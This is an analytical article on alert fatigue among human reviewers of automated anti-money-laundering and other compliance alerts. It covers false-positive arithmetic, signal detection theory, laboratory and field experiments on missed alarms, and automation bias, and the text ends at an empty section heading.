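# Alert fatigue and human review in AI-driven compliance monitoring

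## How automated monitoring produces alerts and why most are false

Compliance monitoring is how banks, brokers, hospitals and other regulated bodies check their own activity for breaches of the law. A large bank handles far more payments than its staff could read, so software checks them first. When a payment matches a suspicious pattern, the software raises an alert for a person to review. The reviewer usually decides that the activity is innocent and records the alert as a false positive.

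People who run monitoring teams have long worried about alert fatigue, a decline in the care or speed with which people respond to alerts after seeing many that were false or repeated. Hospitals, computer security teams and baggage screeners face similar problems. Anti-money-laundering (AML) work in banks is a good example of how alerts arise because the process has a definite end point. In the United States, a financial institution that suspects a crime must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Many other countries call the same document a suspicious transaction report.

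### From payment to report

Suppose a café owner deposits cash into the business account nine times in two weeks, each time slightly less than the amount the bank must report to the government. Investigators call this pattern structuring. It is a textbook sign of money laundering, but a café with steady takings might do it by accident.

The bank's payment systems record the deposits and pass them to a monitoring platform. *The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021), based on 63 interviews with compliance staff, regulators, police and technology specialists, found that this transfer mostly happens in daily, weekly or monthly batches. The money has therefore usually moved before any check, although a few younger firms check payments in real time and hold suspicious ones.

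The platform then tests the deposits in one of two ways. The more common, rules-based method searches for patterns the bank has defined in advance, such as repeated payments just under a round figure. The behavioural method compares customers with their own past activity or with similar customers. Both methods use a threshold, the score or amount above which the monitor raises an alert, and banks often set different thresholds for different groups of customers. A rule for the café might count cash deposits just below the amount that must be reported and raise an alert at the fifth. At this point the count has reached the threshold, but nobody has formed a suspicion.

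Redhead found three levels of review in the largest firms. Level 1 reviewers remove the obvious false positives and can close an alert outright. Level 2 reviewers look for real grounds for concern. Level 3 reviewers, who have more experience and better data, investigate the remaining alerts and recommend whether the bank's reporting officer should file a report. Level 1 and 2 teams often sit in another country and have little information beyond the customer's file and the internet. The first person to review the café's deposits may therefore close the alert because the customer sells coffee and cafés take cash.

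Most investigators work on this first step. The consultancy EY (2018) surveyed banks, mainly about their European operations, and found that 67% of investigators did initial review, 22% did more detailed second-level work, 7% handled regulatory filings and 4% checked quality.

Official figures on that first step are limited. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) divides the work into six stages: running a monitoring system, reviewing alerts, turning some alerts into cases, reviewing the cases, documenting decisions not to report, and filing. FinCEN estimated costs for only the last three stages because it lacked detailed information on the first three. For an alert that had already become a case, it allowed 20 minutes to consider whether to report and 25 minutes to document a decision not to.

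### What else gets monitored, and where the AI sits

Transaction monitoring is one of three main kinds of automated monitoring. The second is screening, in which software compares the names of customers and payees with sanctions lists, lists of politicians and other prominent officials, and adverse news stories. Names are poor identifiers, so screening produces many near matches that a person must clear. The *2025 Financial Crime Benchmarking Survey and Report* (2026), which the industry group 1LoD conducted and the software vendor WorkFusion published, describes "huge numbers of exceptions and queries" from screening. In the same survey, 94% of banks named high manual workloads as their key operating challenge in AML and customer checks. The third kind is communications surveillance, in which software searches the messages of a firm's staff for signs of misconduct.

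When Redhead was writing, banks were using machine-learning models trained on past decisions to sort customers into risk groups, test thresholds, and rank new alerts by their resemblance to old ones. At some banks, the model also closed alerts it scored as false, so no person saw them. Fewer banks were experimenting with models that search for unusual clusters without labelled examples.

Language models came later and are mostly used closer to the human review stage. Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025) reports on 125 banks, credit unions and digital banks, and its cover includes a link to the vendor Hawk. Just over 20% of respondents regularly used AI for AML transaction monitoring. When asked which techniques they used for this monitoring, 65% named machine learning, 44% generative AI and 11% AI agents. For case investigation, 21% used AI agents.

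*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives a detailed design for using a language model at level 1. The model receives the rule that fired, the transactions, the customer's profile, the bank's own policies and earlier cases. It recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and provides a confidence level, written reasons, citations to the evidence and suggested next steps. The reviewer would therefore receive each alert with a recommendation already attached. The team tested the design on synthetic alerts, so its value on a real bank's alerts is still unknown.

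### The arithmetic of rare events

So many alerts are false mainly because what the monitor is meant to detect is rare, though poorly maintained systems also contribute. Five quantities are enough to show the effect of rarity.

- Base rate = true violations ÷ all monitored items
- Recall = true violations that raise an alert ÷ all true violations
- Precision = true alerts ÷ all alerts (medical papers call this positive predictive value)
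- Reviewer hit rate = true alerts that the reviewer recognises as true ÷ all true alerts
- End-to-end detection = recall × reviewer hit rate

Precision is the one that reviewers feel, since it describes what lands in their queue. It depends on the base rate *b*, the recall *r*, and the share *f* of innocent items that the monitor flags by mistake:

precision = (*b* × *r*) ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

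The first term in the denominator stands for true alerts and the second for false ones. When violations are rare, (1 − *b*) is close to 1, and even a small *f* can make the second term much larger than the first.

An illustrative example makes the sizes concrete. Its figures are invented and describe no real bank.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Items monitored per month | 1,000,000 | assumed |
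| True violations among them | 500 | assumed; a base rate of 0.05% |
| Recall | 80% | assumed |
| Share of innocent items flagged | 1% | assumed |
| True alerts | 400 | 80% of 500 |
| False alerts | 9,995 | 1% of 999,500 |
| All alerts | 10,395 | 400 + 9,995 |
| Precision | 3.8% | 400 ÷ 10,395 |
| Review time available | 2,400 hours | 20 reviewers × 120 hours each |
| Time per alert | about 14 minutes | 144,000 minutes ÷ 10,395 |

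This monitor catches 80% of violations and flags only 1% of compliant items, yet a reviewer will close about 25 false alerts for every true one. Even if it caught every violation, only 500 of its 10,495 alerts would be true, a precision of 4.8%. If 5% of items were violations, the same monitor's precision would be about 81%. At the original base rate, its false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.04% for half of its alerts to be true.

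A monitor can achieve high precision at a low base rate, but it may miss most of what it is meant to catch. Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, trained models on synthetic payments of which about 0.1% were laundering, and set the threshold so that roughly nine alerts in ten would be true. On 1.43 million test transactions, their main model raised 72 alerts, of which 64 were correct. But those 64 were only about 4% of the laundering in the test data. A low share of false positives therefore does not prove that a monitor is good, and the figure means little without recall.

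The last formula includes the reviewers' hit rate, the share of true alerts they recognise. In the example, end-to-end detection is 80% (400 of 500 violations) if reviewers recognise every true alert, and 56% (280 violations) if they recognise 70%. When a true alert has to pass several levels of review, the hit rates multiply, so if three levels each forward 90% of the true alerts they receive, only 73% get through all three.

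### How large the share is in practice

People in the industry often say that 90 to 95% of AML alerts are false, but the figure is hard to trace. *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, Furst's guest post on the vendor DataVisor's site, attributes the range to a report by the consultancy PwC. Joshua Fruth gave slightly higher figures in a 2018 Reuters column, *Anti-money laundering controls failing to detect terrorists, cartels, and sanctioned states*. He wrote that reviewers close over 95% of alerts as false positives in the first phase and that about 98% never lead to a SAR. Fruth cited no data for either number. He worked for an AML consultancy and argued in the column for a different method of detection.

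Later publications built on these statements. Resistant AI's product sheet, *Alert Prioritization in Transaction Forensics*, converts Fruth's 98% into an "industry average" of 2% of alerts becoming SARs and compares it with 31% for the company's own product. A footnote in McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020) puts the share of false alerts above 90% at most banks. The range was still in use in 2026, when Nahimana and Gaba described false-positive rates as "frequently reported to exceed 90–95%". I found no primary dataset behind either PwC's range or Fruth's numbers.

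The range may still be about right. EY asked banks about the outcomes of their alerts, and the averages differ considerably by line of business.

| Outcome of alerts (EY, 2018) | Retail | Corporate | Wealth | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Led to a SAR | 14% | 6% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Worth investigating, but went no further | 9.1% | 10% | 14% | 6.2% |
| Raised in error because of bad data | 1.1% | 15% | 0.3% | 9% |
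| Stopped at initial triage | 75.7% | 69% | 84.7% | 84.6% |

If every alert that did not end in a SAR counts as false, the share of false alerts ranges from 86% in retail banking to 99.8% in markets. If alerts that deserved a proper investigation count as successes, the retail share falls to about 77%. The sample is small, since most of the survey's percentages are multiples of one nineteenth, which suggests about 19 respondents, and EY sells consulting on these systems. Still, the survey is better evidence than the 90 to 95% figure because banks reported on their own alerts and the categories are defined. In corporate banking, more alerts came from faulty records than led to a SAR.

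The largest count comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group whose member banks have an interest in showing that the present rules waste effort. For its 2018 study, *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 US banks reported that in the previous year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, a ratio of 4%. As FinCEN pointed out when it used the study, the alerts concern only money laundering, while the SARs also include fraud, so the share of laundering alerts that led to a SAR was probably lower. Thirteen of the banks estimated that they filed SARs on 42% of the alerts they turned into cases. At that rate, 640,000 SARs imply about 1.5 million cases, which would mean that reviewers closed roughly nine in ten alerts before the case stage. This is a rough inference, since one case can include several alerts and the fraud reports distort the total, but it is close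 to the commonly quoted figure.

Redhead's wider estimate, based on published figures and interviews, is that 70 to 95% of transaction-monitoring alerts are false and 2 to 10% lead to a report. Most of the people he interviewed put the false share at 80 to 90% and thought the numbers had barely changed in decades. Redhead's range seems the safest summary for conventional AML systems.

Not every kind of alert is mostly false. Redhead's interviewees estimated that 50 to 60% of customer referrals made by staff, rather than by software, end in a report. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because staff have already discarded the ordinary cases, which raises the base rate. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes another exception, in alerts about money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to pass funds along. In the first month of live use of a new detection model, with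 three full-time analysts, the share of worthwhile alerts rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89%, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. But these results cover one month at one institution and a single, well-described type of crime. The analysts were also shown a narrative, written by a language model, explaining why each account looked risky, so their agreement with the detection model is weaker evidence than an independent check would be.

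Outside transaction monitoring, false-positive figures are either worse or unavailable. In sanctions screening, the Bank Policy Institute reports a median true-match rate of 0.00004%, apparently as a share of everything screened, and some banks had no true customer matches. If so, that is one match in 2.5 million checks. This figure is closer to a base rate than a false-positive share, but with so few true matches, list-matching software would need extraordinary accuracy to produce a queue of mostly true alerts.

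For staff communications, the most recent evidence is a 1LoD survey of senior surveillance and compliance staff, commissioned by the surveillance vendor Shield. In *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay*, Bacudo (2026) reported in September that more than 90% of the institutions still worked in "alert-heavy environments" and that 52% called false positives a highly significant issue, with no meaningful improvement since 2024. These are respondents' opinions, which can't be converted into a false-positive rate. EY's (2025) summary of a survey of Nordic banks describes high false-positive rates and an expected rise in alerts over two years, but it gives no percentage.

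### What a closed alert proves

All the AML figures rely on reviewers to decide which alerts were false, a weakness that bears directly on alert fatigue. In a process diagram by PwC (2019), an alert that the investigator considers not suspicious is "treated as a false positive and discounted with no further work performed". If the café owner was laundering money but the level 1 reviewer closed the alert, the bank's statistics would still count it as a false positive.

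Banks can learn whether a fraud or sanctions alert was correct, because fraud victims call them and investigators can confirm or rule out a sanctions match. They rarely find out for money laundering alerts. As one European investigator told Redhead, "Launderers don't leave a calling card." Filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not settle the question either, because it records a suspicion and banks seldom hear what came of it. Among the US banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs prompted a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement, according to the Bank Policy Institute.

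In the illustrative example, a bank with perfect reviewers would record 9,995 false positives out of 10,395 alerts, or 96.2%. If the reviewers missed 30% of the true alerts, the bank would record 10,115, or 97.3%. The 120 missed violations would raise the recorded share of false positives by only about one percentage point, which the bank could easily mistake for ordinary monthly variation.

Published false-positive shares, even good ones, are therefore a measure of reviewers' workload and almost no guide to their accuracy. False alerts clearly take up time, since reviewers in the example spend 96% of their 2,400 hours on innocent activity. If reviewers recognise 90% of true alerts however many false ones surround them, a bank can handle the extra work by hiring. If the false alerts lower that hit rate to 70%, reviewers miss another 80 violations a month that the system had flagged. The question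 is whether alert volume lowers the hit rate or only takes up reviewers' time.

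## What frequent false alarms do to reviewers

People use "alert fatigue" for several different problems. A reviewer may stop trusting the monitor's alerts, or may come to expect innocence because nearly every customer in the queue is innocent. A reviewer's attention may drift after hours of similar cases. Or a reviewer may be alert but have only five minutes for a case that needs twenty. Any of these can lower the reviewer hit rate, but they have different causes, so a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

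Since banks rarely learn which alerts were true, the experiments on hit rates come from psychology laboratories, airports, medical imaging and computer security.

### Stricter reviewers and less able reviewers

Psychologists describe this kind of judgement with signal detection theory, which assumes that each alert leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion. True alerts look more suspicious than false ones on average, but the two groups overlap, so an honest café owner's deposits can look more suspicious than a careful money launderer's. The reviewer therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion, and escalates every alert above it.

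Two rates are enough to describe a reviewer. The hit rate, *H*, is the share of true alerts that the reviewer escalates, and *F* is the share of false alerts that the reviewer escalates.

- Ability to tell true from false: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)
- Criterion: c = −½ × (z(*H*) + z(*F*))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A reviewer who cannot tell true alerts from false ones at all has a d′ of 0. When c is 0, the reviewer is as likely to miss a true alert as to escalate a false one. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards closing alerts.

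The invented bank from the previous section, with 400 true and 9,995 false alerts a month, shows why the distinction matters.

| Reviewers | d′ | c | True alerts escalated | False alerts escalated | Total escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 0 | 337 (84%) | 1,586 (16%) | 1,923 |
| Stricter | 2 | 0.5 | 277 (69%) | 668 (7%) | 945 |
| Less able | 1 | 0 | 277 (69%) | 3,084 (31%) | 3,361 |

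The stricter team and the less able team miss the same 123 violations, but the stricter team can still tell true alerts from false ones as well as before. It needs a reason to lower its cut-off for escalation, such as a different expectation of how many alerts are true or more weight on missing one, and the bank must accept more false escalations in return. The less able team needs better records, training, rest or time. Telling it to escalate more would recover some violations but send even more innocent customers to level 2.

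### Losing trust in the alarm

In the cry-wolf effect, named after the fable, each false alarm gives people a little more reason to expect the next one to be false. After enough of them, people respond late or not at all, even to true alarms.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four laboratory experiments on the effect of frequent false alarms, with 256 students. Participants running a simulated chemical plant did mental arithmetic while choosing whether to send each container back for rework. An alarm marked some containers as faulty. It worked equally well for everybody, but the researchers varied how many containers were really faulty, so its precision ranged from 10% to 90%.

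In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether an alarm was true. By the second half, those whose alarms were true 10% of the time acted on about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time acted on almost all of them. These averages suggest probability matching, in which people respond to roughly the same share of alarms as they believe to be true. Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that most of their participants behaved this way.

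The individual records were more varied. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Most students who answered only some alarms answered more than matching would predict. For example, when half the alarms were true, they answered 66%.

Matching, which means answering the same share of alarms as are true, is a poor strategy for anyone who cannot check them. If 30% of alarms are true, a person who ignores them all is right 70% of the time. A person who answers a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and catches true alarms only by luck.

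The cry-wolf effect almost vanished in the second experiment, where 80 students could check an alarm against other data. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't do the arithmetic. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, most students kept checking, and they made the right decision on 98% of alarms. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference in a test with 60 new students. But when another 60 students had a third task to do as well, the effect returned among the 12 with the least precise alarm, three of whom ignored more than 90% of alarms.

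A level 1 reviewer's whole job is to check, as in the second experiment. This is encouraging for banks that give reviewers good records and enough time. The first experiment may be the better guide where reviewers have little beyond the customer's file, as Redhead found in many offshore teams. The students also worked for less than half an hour per experiment after practice, so none of them had dealt with months of false alerts, as bank reviewers have.

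False alarms may also make reviewers trust a monitor less when it raises no alarm. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and staying passive when there is none "reliance". Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images, with a red or green cue before most of them. They measured how far each cue shifted a student's criterion for reporting a 3, compared with having no cue. Changing how often the green cue was wrong had no significant effect on compliance with the red one. But when red cues were right only 75% of the time, students stopped relying on green cues too, although 90% of those were correct.

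Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover, so the question remains open. Spillover matters little for AML reviewers, who normally see only what the software has flagged. It matters more in communications surveillance, where staff may also search messages themselves. Distrust also hurt performance in the digit task. In the last block, students with the less accurate cues reached a d′ of 1.46, but they would have reached 1.93 by always following the cue.

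### When true alerts are rare

People are also more likely to miss something simply because it is rare, with or without an alarm. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. For a reviewer who sees only alerts, the relevant prevalence is the monitor's precision, meaning the share of alerts that flag real violations.

Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in the laboratory in 2005. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that their participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

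The usual explanation is that after many images without a target, searchers demand stronger evidence before calling something a target and also give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes how people looking for rare targets inspect less of the display before they answer "absent", so they may never look at the target. Some researchers add a third cause, which is that searchers have pressed the same key so often that they press it again out of habit.

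*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion moved towards "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. They became stricter reviewers, in the terms of the table above, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because the most extreme results came from small studies and usable data were available for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons. In most of the low-prevalence conditions, 2% to 5% of trials had targets, which is close to the precision of an ordinary AML queue.

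In these laboratory studies, the criterion moved further when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, but money laundering reviewers at banks almost never learn this. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in real work. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people even shift the other way and start to count borderline items as targets. A bank can still create lopsided feedback by accident. If level 2 reviewers send weak escalations back with a complaint and nobody discovers wrongly closed alerts, level 1 reviewers hear about only one kind of error, which would plausibly push the criterion upwards.

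Experience offers little protection against the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and US airport screeners both show the effect, and the meta-analysis found no significant difference between professionals and novices. However, the experiment in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

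A second opinion may not help much. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed the answers of students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them, and majority votes of seven people did slightly worse. Voting cancels errors that differ from person to person, but here the rarity of cancerous cells had made everyone less willing to call a cell cancerous. When the typical person misses more than half of the cancerous cells, a majority vote is likely to miss even more. A bank that escalates an alert whenever either of two reviewers wants to would avoid this problem, but it would also escalate more false alerts.

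Since the shift is in the criterion, changing people's expectations should reverse it. Epping and colleagues tested this on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. They varied only the share of cancerous images in a separate set on which workers received feedback. When that share was 50%, workers missed fewer cancers among the unlabelled images than when it was 20%.

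*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven earlier attempts to stop searchers missing rare targets, including pairing searchers and forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. It also raised false alarms, as expected if searchers had lowered their criterion for reporting a target.

### Drifting attention and missing minutes

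Vigilance decline is a drop in detection the longer someone keeps watching. It differs from the low-prevalence effect, which depends on how rare the targets are. The two are easy to confuse because dull work usually involves rare targets.

Findings from the classic vigilance experiments may not apply well to alert review. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in those experiments appeared briefly and then vanished, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the reader moves on. An alert about the café's deposits also stays available, so a reviewer whose mind has wandered can read the file again if they notice the lapse.

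*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) makes it less certain that people do notice. The paper analyses an online experiment in which 60 people each completed 1,420 searches for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task or something else.

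People whose minds had wandered missed more targets and also raised more false alarms. The increase in both errors points to a temporary loss of ability rather than a stricter criterion for reporting targets, which would have reduced false alarms. In most of the statistical comparisons, the rarity of targets added little once the model included mind wandering.

This fits poorly with the meta-analysis, which attributes the effect to the criterion. Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity both makes minds wander and affects answers directly. Their evidence that it makes minds wander is suggestive, since they relied on people's own reports of mind wandering and did not control it. If they are right, breaks and more varied work should prevent some of the misses that researchers have blamed on expectation.

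Time per alert is an unreliable warning sign. In *No stone unturned*, participants turned virtual cubes to find a T on one of the sides, which resembles opening a customer's records more than glancing at a picture does. As usual, they missed targets more often when targets were rare, but they spent no less time on the trials without a target. Reviewers could therefore be missing more without working any faster.

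Frequent alerts can make reviewers miss problems even when they aren't tired, because each alert gets less time. The invented bank has about 14 minutes for each alert. If its alerts double and its staff does not, it will have seven, and some evidence will go unread. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) isolates this problem by using a reviewer that cannot get tired. An AI model checked short financial briefs written by another AI, some of which contained a planted error. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every figure. These results aren't direct evidence about people, but they illustrate how a reviewer with steady attention can miss about half of the errors because it runs out of lookups. Only more staff, faster access to evidence or fewer alerts would fix this kind of shortage.

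### The intrusion-alert experiment

The most direct test of how false alarms affect alert reviewers comes from computer security. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023), 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington acted as junior security analysts. The researchers recruited them in 2019 through computing mailing lists, the IT security office and two security courses.

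Every alert was for "impossible travel", which means two logins to one account from distant cities, too close together in time for someone to have made the trip. In one sample alert, the logins came from Seattle and Moscow 1.75 hours apart. Innocent explanations included mobile devices, cloud servers and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location. Participants had a guide to typical travel times and practised on five alerts. They then judged 50 test alerts, plus two included only to check that they were reading.

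One group saw 25 true and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 true and 43 false. The researchers didn't tell participants the proportion of false alerts or whether their decisions were right. They removed one person who failed a reading check, leaving 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

| Result | 50% false alerts | 86% false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hit rate, median | 83% | 86% |
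| Reviewer hit rate, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Share of escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Share of all decisions that were correct, mean | 75% | 76% |

The paper describes the second group's precision as 47% lower, but the drop from 80% to 33% is 47 percentage points, or 59% in relative terms. That group also took 40% longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The difference in hit rate, which the paper calls sensitivity, was not (p = 0.098).

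Most of the fall in precision occurs because the second group's queue contained fewer true alerts, so it is not strong evidence that false alarms spoil judgement. Suppose a reviewer always escalates 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. In the first group's queue, that reviewer would escalate 20 true alerts and 5 false ones, a precision of 80%. In the second group's queue, the same reviewer would escalate about 5.6 true alerts and 8.6 false ones, a precision of 39%, with no change in ability or criterion. The two groups also had almost identical shares of correct decisions, which supports this explanation.

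The second group escalated more false alerts in total, and one member explained having "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed." But the second group also received more false alerts. It wrongly escalated about 23% of them, compared with about 28% for the first group, as calculated from the group averages.

The hit rates are harder to interpret. Members of the second group had only seven true alerts, so each miss lowered a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points. The means differ by nine points in the direction the fatigue claim predicts, but the medians differ slightly in the opposite direction. A real loss could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size. If the lower mean hit rate is real, its combination with fewer wrong escalations would suggest a slightly stricter criterion for escalating more than a loss of ability.

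People in the second group spent an average of 21 seconds on each alert, against 16 in the first, which fits poorly with the popular picture of a tired reviewer who dismisses everything. They may have distrusted the system and checked more, or they may have seen too few true alerts to learn what one looks like. An experiment by Dutt and colleagues (2012), cited in the paper, supports the second explanation. Participants who had trained on alerts that were 52% true later recognised more threats, with fewer false alarms, than those who had trained on alerts that were 12% true. If this explanation is right, the problem is a loss of ability, and the remedy would be practice on true cases.

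The experiment supports part of the common claim. Participants whose queue had more false alerts wasted more escalations and took more time. The experiment did not establish that people overlook more attacks, and a session of under an hour could not show the effects of a year of such work. Its worse condition was also milder than many real queues. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), whom the paper also cites, found that people were worse at detecting malicious emails as these became rarer, but only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

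### Airport screeners and their detectors

Airport screeners resolve machine alarms for a living, so they are a closer match for bank reviewers than students are. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested 100 screeners on X-ray images of laptops and other devices, some with bombs inside. For 64 of the 98 screeners in the final analysis, a detector drew a red frame around suspicious areas. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs, and about one in four of its frames was correct.

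Screeners dismissed 42% of the correct alarms when the device was in a separate tray and 54% when it was inside a packed bag. They also missed most of the bombs that the detector did not flag. On those figures, screener and detector together found roughly 50% of the bombs in trays and 40% of those in bags, fewer than the detector would have found alone.

The researchers call this a cry-wolf effect, and it may be one, but no group worked with a detector that gave fewer false alarms, so the experiment cannot show that false alarms caused the dismissals. A bomb inside a laptop is hard to recognise, and screeners may have looked carefully at the frame and seen nothing wrong. Applying the formulas for d′ and c to the average responses to alarms gives a d′ of about 1.3 for both trays and bags, while the criterion rises from about 0.5 to 0.75. This rough calculation suggests that, when the images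 were harder, screeners were less willing to accept an alarm but no worse at telling true alarms from false ones.

In a later study, *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of wrong alarm. They tested 112 professional screeners and analysed data from 99. A plain false alarm marked a harmless bag. A miscue marked a harmless spot in a bag that had a gun or knife somewhere else. One group saw only false alarms, another only miscues and a third an equal mixture, and each group saw 32 wrong alarms.

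Screeners' miss rate for knives was about eight percentage points higher when the detector gave miscues. The three groups did not differ in the share of bombs they found (90% to 93%) or how long they took. Miscues seem to lead people to search the wrong place and then stop looking. Lost trust is an unlikely explanation, since all three groups reported the same level of trust in the detector.

Something similar could happen in a bank when an alert names the wrong problem. If the software flags the café's cash deposits for structuring, the reviewer may find that the deposits are ordinary takings and close the alert without checking the outgoing transfers. An alert on a guilty customer could therefore still mislead the reviewer, though no experiment has tested this on bank reviewers. A weapon or bomb appeared in 24% of the study's images, far more often than screeners see one at work, and the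 researchers expect miscues to do more harm when targets are rarer.

In both studies, screeners got the ten-minute break that European rules require after about 20 minutes of continuous screening, so the results provide little evidence about long, unbroken shifts.

### When quick closing makes sense

When so few alerts are true, some of what managers call fatigue may be good judgement. Manzey and colleagues make this point about the students in their study. Ignoring every alarm produced the most correct decisions when the students could not check alarms, most alarms were false, and missing a real problem was as bad as responding to a false alarm.

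Decision theory gives the exact condition. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use the standard rule for security alerts, which is to escalate when the probability that an alert is true exceeds

cost of a needless escalation ÷ (cost of a needless escalation + cost of a miss)

If a miss costs ten times as much as a needless escalation, the reviewer should escalate an alert only when its chance of being true is above 1 ÷ 11, or 9.1%. An average alert at the invented bank has a 3.8% chance of being true, so without further evidence the reviewer should close it. Escalating everything becomes the better choice only when a miss costs at least 25 times as much as a needless escalation.

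Reviewers can investigate an alert before deciding, but that takes time. *Counting the Bandages* compares the time a full check takes with the expected time lost to the error it might prevent. In its example, a full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, so checking saves time on average when more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error. The invented bank spends 2,400 hours on full review for 400 true alerts, or six hours for each. If full review recognises every true alert, it is worthwhile when finding one violation is worth more than six hours of a reviewer's time.

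A reviewer's incentives may differ from the bank's. A manager can count closed alerts every day, but a wrongly closed alert seldom comes to light, so a reviewer under pressure to clear the queue faces almost no consequences for a miss. Closing alerts quickly can then be rational for the reviewer even when it is bad for the bank, and more rest would not change that.

The same reasoning extends to the criterion, because signal detection theory also gives the best one for a known mix of alerts:

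best c = ln[(false alerts × cost of a needless escalation) ÷ (true alerts × cost of a miss)] ÷ d′

For the 2022 airport study, the formula gives a criterion of about 0.8 if the two errors are equally bad, close to the one the screeners used with packed bags. If a missed bomb is ten times as bad as a needless search, it gives about −1, which would mean opening far more bags. The screeners behaved roughly as if the two errors mattered equally. That may be because the bombs were simulated, and we can't conclude that screeners do the same at work. A positive criterion alone does not prove that anyone is tired.

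The evidence that would separate a sensible reviewer from a fatigued one is mostly about what makes the hit rate change.

| Cause of missed alerts | The hit rate should fall | The hit rate should recover |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate quick closing | when a miss costs the reviewer little | when the bank raises the price of a miss |
| Lost trust | after many false alerts from the same rule | when that rule improves or checking gets easier |
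| Expecting innocence | when true alerts become rarer in the queue | when reviewers see more true cases and learn the answers |
| Drifting attention | late in a long spell of review | after a break |
| Too few minutes | when the queue grows faster than the staff | when each alert gets more time |

A reviewer who deliberately closes weak alerts quickly to save time for strong ones will also spend very different amounts of time on the two, while a reviewer who has stopped paying attention will spend about as long on each. A bank that records when reviewers open and close each alert can look for this difference, and for changes over a shift, without knowing which alerts were true. Finding out whether the hit rate has fallen requires re-examining a sample of the closed alerts.

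## When reviewers defer to the machine's verdict

Older alerts contained little more than the name of the rule that triggered them. Newer ones often include a verdict too, such as a risk score, a "low priority" label or a paragraph from a language model recommending closure. The reviewer then has to judge both the customer's activity and the verdict.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's verdict, or its failure to flag anything, without enough checking. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting errors into two forms. A commission error is acting on a wrong verdict, as when a reviewer closes the café owner's alert because the software scored it low. An omission error is overlooking a problem because the machine did not flag it. The airport screeners who missed most of the bombs their detector had not marked may have made omission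 errors.

A whole firm can make an omission error. In June 2026 the brokerage Merrill Lynch agreed to pay $7.5 million for failing to file hundreds of suspicious activity reports. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026), the firm had left a known flaw in its monitoring software uncorrected for years. FinTech Global's *Why Merrill Lynch's $7.5m penalty should worry AML teams*, which relays a software vendor's account, adds that the system's configuration kept many suspicious events from reaching investigators. Investigators could not have caught those events by reviewing alerts more carefully.

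Agreeing with a machine is often sensible, so to show that someone deferred too much, a researcher has to know what that person would have decided alone. This makes good evidence on automation bias scarce.

### Distrust and deference in the same queue

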